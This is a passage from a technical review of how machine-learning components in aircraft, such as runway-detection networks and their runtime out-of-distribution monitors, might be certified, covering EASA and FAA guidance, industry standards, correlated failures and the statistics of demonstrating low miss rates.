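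On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as "a new set of detailed specifications on artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthiness". It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

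The new rules will probably keep the monitoring objectives in some form, since the terms of reference make the 2024 concept paper their basis, but the wording could change. EASA's slides on the proposal show that it keeps some of the paper's ethics objectives and moves others elsewhere. In *Navigating the Runway*, the trade publisher Halldale describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent, so they are unlikely to prescribe a particular kind of detector.

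The law behind the rules is also changing. In May 2026 the Council of the European Union told its delegations that member states' representatives had confirmed a compromise text amending both the AI Act and the aviation law.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its advisory concept paper (EASA, 2026), with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, for which the human user may be remote or absent. The monitor matters more in Level 3 systems because nobody on board may be able to notice a wrong output or take over after an alarm, so the fallback would have to be automatic.

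### The industry standard and the FAA

EASA expects to take some of the detail from an industry standard. Two aerospace standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

The standard is behind schedule. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) for an FAA technical meeting that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so developers may have the standard for months before they have examples of how to apply it.

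EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the draft a "process standard". Such a standard usually specifies which activities developers should carry out and what evidence they should keep, as DO-178C does for conventional software. ED-324 is unlikely to set a detection rate for every monitor, because the rate an aircraft needs depends on what the network does and how often it fails. Publication would not make the standard law, but regulators generally recognise such documents as one acceptable way to comply with their rules.

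In the United States, the FAA set out its position in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which imposes no requirements. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA favours working within existing aviation rules, starting with lower-risk applications and using industry standards. The general safety rules therefore still apply, including the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures, but applicants have no agreed way to show that a neural network meets them.

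### Limiting what a failure can do

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by using the network only where a failure has minor consequences. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, a case study hosted by NASA, explore this with a hypothetical system that reads airport signs during taxiing. Aviation software has a design assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety. The same network appears in three versions of the system:

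| Version | What the system does | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns of signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if the pilot does not react | C |
| Autonomy | Guides an aircraft that taxies by itself | B or A |

The first version qualifies for level D because the pilot can still see the signs and remains in control. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a developer can meet DO-178C's objectives at this level without waiting for a new standard. Verification at level D consists mainly of testing, supported by requirements reviews and an analysis of test coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the training images as part of the network's requirements and review them for accuracy and consistency. They discuss additional safeguards for the higher levels.

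The example also shows how undemanding level D can be. The team generated about 1,000 images of four airports in a flight simulator, kept 500, and added about 50 real frames from online videos. They shuffled the synthetic images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the same sign could appear in both. The network must achieve a "precision" above 95%, a figure they say they chose arbitrarily. They define precision as correct detections divided by the number of signs present, which is normally called recall. A network could therefore meet the requirement while reporting many signs that don't exist.

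The system is supposed to work in normal light and clear visibility, but none of the listed requirements covers recognising when those conditions no longer hold. That is tolerable if the pilot reads every sign, but less so if pilots get used to listening instead of looking. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that people may over-trust the output of AI systems.

This approach doesn't help much with an automatic landing system, whose output guides the aircraft near the ground. If a designer gives the network a low assurance level and relies on a monitor to catch its errors, the monitor has to prevent accidents and therefore needs a correspondingly high assurance level. That level is much harder to reach for an OOD detector than for a simple position check.

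### What the texts leave to the developer

EASA's five monitoring objectives require "the ability to monitor" but specify no minimum detection rate, limit on false alarms or test set. On a literal reading, Dario and colleagues' runway monitors would largely meet EXP-05, even though their image check was hardly better than random rejection.

Regulators have good reasons not to set one limit for all systems. A detector that misses half of all unfamiliar inputs may be adequate for a system that reads signs but useless for one that lands an aircraft. However, developers who choose their own limits can choose ones that their detector will meet. SMIRK's detector passed its safety case because the limit on missed pedestrians was generous. A regulator would have to examine the limits as carefully as the results.

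The texts also leave the developer to define what counts as familiar. EXP-05 refers to "specified" boundaries, and the applicant specifies them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes a method for defining the operational design domain because, it says, EASA gives developers no further guidance on the concept. An earlier paper, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), presents its account of such domains as the first rigorous one for aviation.

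After setting the boundaries of the ODD, the developer has to show that the data cover it. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) interpret EASA's guidelines as requiring complete coverage. If a developer divides each of the six position and attitude ranges into ten intervals, there are a million combinations, and the roughly 110,000 training images in LARD 2.0 could cover at most about 11% of them. Including weather, light and the runway's appearance multiplies the number of combinations further. The developer must therefore decide how coarse the intervals can be, and whether an image from a combination with no training images counts as in-distribution.

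Carmakers following ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles that supplements the industry's existing safety standards, derive safety requirements for the AI system, support them with an assurance argument and plan measures for after release. Like EASA's objectives, the specification provides a framework for the evidence but sets no target for a particular detector, which carmakers determine through the vehicle's safety analysis.

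## Can a miss rate be shown to be low enough?

A developer can derive the limit for a monitor from the rest of the safety analysis. If the network makes a dangerous error on a share *p* of landings and the monitor misses a share *m* of those errors, then

$$P(\text{undetected error}) = p \times m$$

Suppose the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 landings. A monitor with an independent miss rate of 1% leaves one undetected error per 100,000 landings. A monitor that misses 80% of the network's errors, as Dario and colleagues' box monitor did on clean images, leaves 80 per 100,000, only a fifth fewer than with no monitor.

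Detecting an error doesn't by itself prevent an accident. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, uses separate probabilities for detection, for the intervention coming in time, and for a timely intervention containing the failure. If a monitor detects 99% of errors, the fallback starts in time after 95% of those detections, and a timely fallback works 95% of the time, the system contains only 89% of errors. In the example above, about 11 landings in 100,000 would then end badly instead of one.

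### Errors and misses tend to coincide

The multiplication is exact if *m* is the miss rate on the errors that this network makes in service. Developers usually have only a miss rate from a benchmark or an earlier version of the network, and using it means assuming that the monitor does equally well on whatever errors this network makes.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two components that both have to fail before the system does:

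$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ are the two components' average failure rates, and θᴬ and θᴮ are their chances of failing on a particular input. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other.

It can easily dominate. Suppose that one landing in 100 is into low sun. The network makes an error on 5% of those landings and on 0.05% of the others, or about 0.1% overall. The monitor would miss half of the errors in low sun and 0.5% of the rest, which averages about 1% over all landings. Multiplying the averages gives one undetected error in 100,000 landings, but the landings into low sun alone contribute

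$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.00025$$

or 25 in 100,000.

A detector that reads the network's own features is especially likely to have this problem, because neither it nor the network can use a detail that the features leave out. Training both on the same images also links their errors, since both will have seen few examples of any kind of runway that is rare in the data.

Even programs that share neither code nor data fail together more often than they would by chance. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and far more of their failures coincided than if they had failed independently.

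### A better network can weaken its monitor

The miss rate can also change when the network improves. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by trial and error and saved it at five stages. The monitor was a conventional program that used a laser scanner to find obstacles and braked if the car got too close.

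Each version drove 2,400 simulated trips without the monitor. The team then replayed the trips with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before each crash. These are the results for the second and fifth versions in two kinds of traffic:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes the monitor failed to prevent | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 24% | 0.120 |
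| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 43% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 25% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 40% | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second in heavier traffic, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. It would have been safer if the monitor's miss rate had stayed below 34%. Estimating the fifth version's accidents from its own crash rate and the miss rate measured on the second would underestimate them by 39%, averaged over the study's four traffic levels.

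This probably happened because the network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were hard for the monitor to prevent. Shared features can't explain it, because the monitor used a different sensor and no machine learning.

The result shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is. All five versions came from one training run and crashed every few kilometres, so they were far from a finished product. Between the first and second versions, the crash rate in normal traffic nearly halved and the monitor's miss rate didn't change. Terrosi and colleagues make the same reservation but conclude that developers need to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network, which is a heavy burden for a team that retrains often.

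### How many errors does a test need?

Suppose a monitor catches all of the *n* errors in a test, and the errors are independent. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Supporting a miss rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 errors without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to about 470.

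Each trial of the detector is an error by the network, and a good network makes few errors. The table below assumes one dangerous error per 10,000 flight hours. The targets are the usual ones for failures the FAA classes as major, hazardous and catastrophic. The last column uses Littlewood and Rushby's example of a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Target per flight hour | Allowed miss rate | Errors needed, with no misses | Flight hours | Time for the fleet |
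|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 10% | 30 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 0.001% | 300,000 | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

The number of flight hours needed is 3 divided by the target, so testing the monitor separately saves no time if the errors have to arise naturally. A team can save time by provoking errors in a simulator, but the measured miss rate then depends on the mix of errors the team chooses.

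Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for conventional software. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Ten copies would reduce that to 114,000 years. They also considered extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

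Splitting the system into redundant parts doesn't avoid the problem, because someone then has to show that the parts rarely fail together. Suppose each part fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two parts would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the actual rate were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still not reveal a joint failure. The testers might take this as evidence of independence and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of about 1,000.

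These arguments are decades old, but they depend on statistics, not on how developers write or train the program. Littlewood likewise writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that developers can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

### Frames are not trials

Camera frames from the same approach are not independent trials, because whatever lets the monitor catch an error in one frame will usually let it catch the same error in the next. A camera takes about 770 frames on each approach. If the network made errors throughout 1,000 approaches and the monitor caught them all, the formula would give a bound of 0.0004% when each of the 770,000 frames is counted as a trial. If each approach counts as one trial, the bound is 0.3%.

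Approaches to the same runway aren't independent either, so Dario and colleagues split their data by runway. Their test set has 79 runways. Even if the monitor missed no errors at any of them, the upper bound on the share of runways where it misses errors would still be about 4%. That bound also assumes the 79 are a random sample of the runways the aircraft will use.

Littlewood and Rushby call testing "statistically valid" if test cases appear with the same probabilities as in real operation and the testers can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. They consider it feasible to demonstrate failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 this way. But testers can't draw a representative sample of OOD inputs, because nobody knows how often a future aircraft will meet a cracked lens, volcanic ash or a kind of runway light that doesn't exist yet.

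The choice of test sample can determine the measured miss rate. In Dario and colleagues' experiment, the image-statistics monitor missed none of the network's errors under medium defocus blur and 84% under medium frosted blur. A tester could report any miss rate from 0% to 84% by changing the mix of the two blurs. Conformal calibration, which Sinha and colleagues used for taxiing, doesn't solve this, because its bound holds only if future faults resemble the recorded ones.

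### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby offer a valid way to multiply two probabilities. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, but the secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have none.

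Let *p*ᴬ be the probability that the complex channel fails when it is needed. For the simple channel, *p*ᴮ is the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the simple channel. It doesn't vary from one input to the next, so a hard input can't make it more likely, and

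$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

In practice, assessors don't know either number, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for common causes:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

If *C* is 10⁻⁵, *P*ᴬ is 10⁻³ and *P*ᴮ is 10⁻², the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from *C*, so improving the channels could at most halve it.

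For aircraft, they replace the complex channel's failure probability with its failure rate, and *C* with a rate for failures of shared parts, such as sensors. They suggest that assessors could credibly put the probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. If a network makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, even a probability of 10⁻⁴ gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target for catastrophic failures, before adding the rate for shared parts. They hope that experience with the most rigorously developed aviation software will support lower probabilities.

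This argument doesn't work for an OOD detector, because a single missed error in testing disproves perfection. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the idea to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a monitor that misses most errors is far from quasi-perfect too.

A box monitor makes only a few comparisons, so engineers could prove it correct. However, the proof would show only that the program raises an alarm when a value leaves its range. It would not show whether the runway box is wrong when that happens, which varies from image to image. Littlewood and Rushby warn that there is little point in a perfect monitor for a property that is a poor indicator of danger.

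They cite a 1997 incident in which the pilots of an Airbus A300 were recovering from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40° per second as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The roll rates were real, and the monitor had worked as specified. An OOD detector could fail in the same way, since an aircraft in trouble is likely to produce unusual images.

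Suppressing false alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer checked for low fuel, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. This made the backup depend on the main computers it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

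### Simple rules and other sensors

The position check in a landing system is a much better candidate for a possibly perfect channel, because its rules are simple enough to verify. But even a perfect check would ensure only that the system never uses the network outside the approach cone. In Dario and colleagues' experiment, 77% of the network's errors passed this check, so the calculation for errors inside the cone would hardly change.

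*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of monitors, which it calls guards, because they need more assurance than the learned sensor and learning could make their behaviour unverifiable. This is sensible where a simple guard can do the job, but a guard that checks whether a box surrounds a runway has to recognise a runway, and nobody has a simple program that does this reliably. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) acknowledges that it is hard to build guards that don't need AI to perceive their surroundings. An engineer interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) complained that "safety is now moved from the model to the monitor".

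Another sensor can avoid some of this. For example, a landing system could compare the camera's position estimate with satellite navigation and reject both if they disagree. Fog on the lens doesn't affect a satellite receiver, so the camera and receiver share fewer causes of failure than a network and a detector that use the same image. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, stress that the benefit depends on how correlated the failures are. They cite the 2003 blackout in North America, where backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

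The second sensor also has to be accurate enough to expose a dangerous error and available whenever the network is in use. If the camera is meant for landing when satellite signals are jammed, satellite positioning can't be used to check it. A radar altimeter would still work, but it measures only height and can't detect a sideways error. As the driving experiment showed, a separate sensor also doesn't guarantee a constant miss rate.

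### Certifying one output at a time

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying individual outputs instead of the whole network. The program makes 1,000 copies of an input, changes each copy slightly at random, and counts how often the network gives the same answer as for the original. It accepts the answer if the count is above a threshold and otherwise flags it for a human expert. The size of the changes and the threshold differ for each class.

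The method targets adversarial inputs. The wrong answers they cause tend to be fragile, so random changes often restore the right answer. In tests on CIFAR-10, the program caught between 86% and 99% of adversarial inputs and accepted between 50% and 99% of genuine ones, depending on the class and network. The best result was 99% on both measures, for frogs on one network. For cats on the same network, it caught 91% of adversarial inputs and accepted 51% of genuine ones. An older method caught at most 57% of adversarial inputs in any class, although it usually accepted more of the genuine ones.

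Katz and colleagues say that the results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards, but that the rates for some classes are high enough. The claim about individual classes is hard to accept because the tests were too small. The test for frogs, for example, had 452 adversarial inputs, and even a perfect score on 452 independent trials would only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 0.7%.

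The test also leaves out the errors that matter most here, because the team first removed every image that the network misclassified without tampering. A network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway may give the same wrong answer after small random changes to the image, and the program would then accept it. The team also calibrated and tested the program with the same kind of attack, which probably makes the results look better than they should, given what Dang and colleagues found about tuning on the expected threat.

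Even when outputs are accepted one at a time, the share of landings with a wrong but accepted output is still the error rate times the miss rate. Computing time could also be a problem. The program took less than 3 milliseconds per image on a laptop, but CIFAR-10 images are tiny. A thousand runs of a ResNet-50 at 7 milliseconds each would take 7 seconds in sequence. A human expert also couldn't examine the flagged outputs during a landing.

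### Asking less of the network

A developer can also change the target. If a missed error would have major but not catastrophic consequences, the first row of the table applies, and the monitor may miss one error in ten. Catching thirty independent errors without a miss would support that figure. A fleet could collect that many errors in about a year by running the network in the background while the crew lands with approved equipment. The developer would still have to repeat the test after retraining, and the evidence would cover only the conditions the fleet had encountered.

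Current certification work mostly follows this route. As of 2024, Katz and colleagues knew of proposals to certify networks to assurance levels D and C, such as Dmitriev and colleagues' sign reader, but of none that had reached level A. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing the trust placed in AI by using several layers of defence and "micro-ODDs", which divide the operating conditions into small regions. For instance, a landing network might have authority only in daylight, at a few surveyed runways, and while the aircraft is high enough to go around safely.

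Such limits reduce the consequences of a miss or the variety of conditions a test has to cover, but they work only if something other than the network enforces them. Simple rules can check height, time of day and choice of runway. A limit such as "no unusual objects on the runway" would need another perception system, and that system's miss rate would also have to be shown to be low enough.
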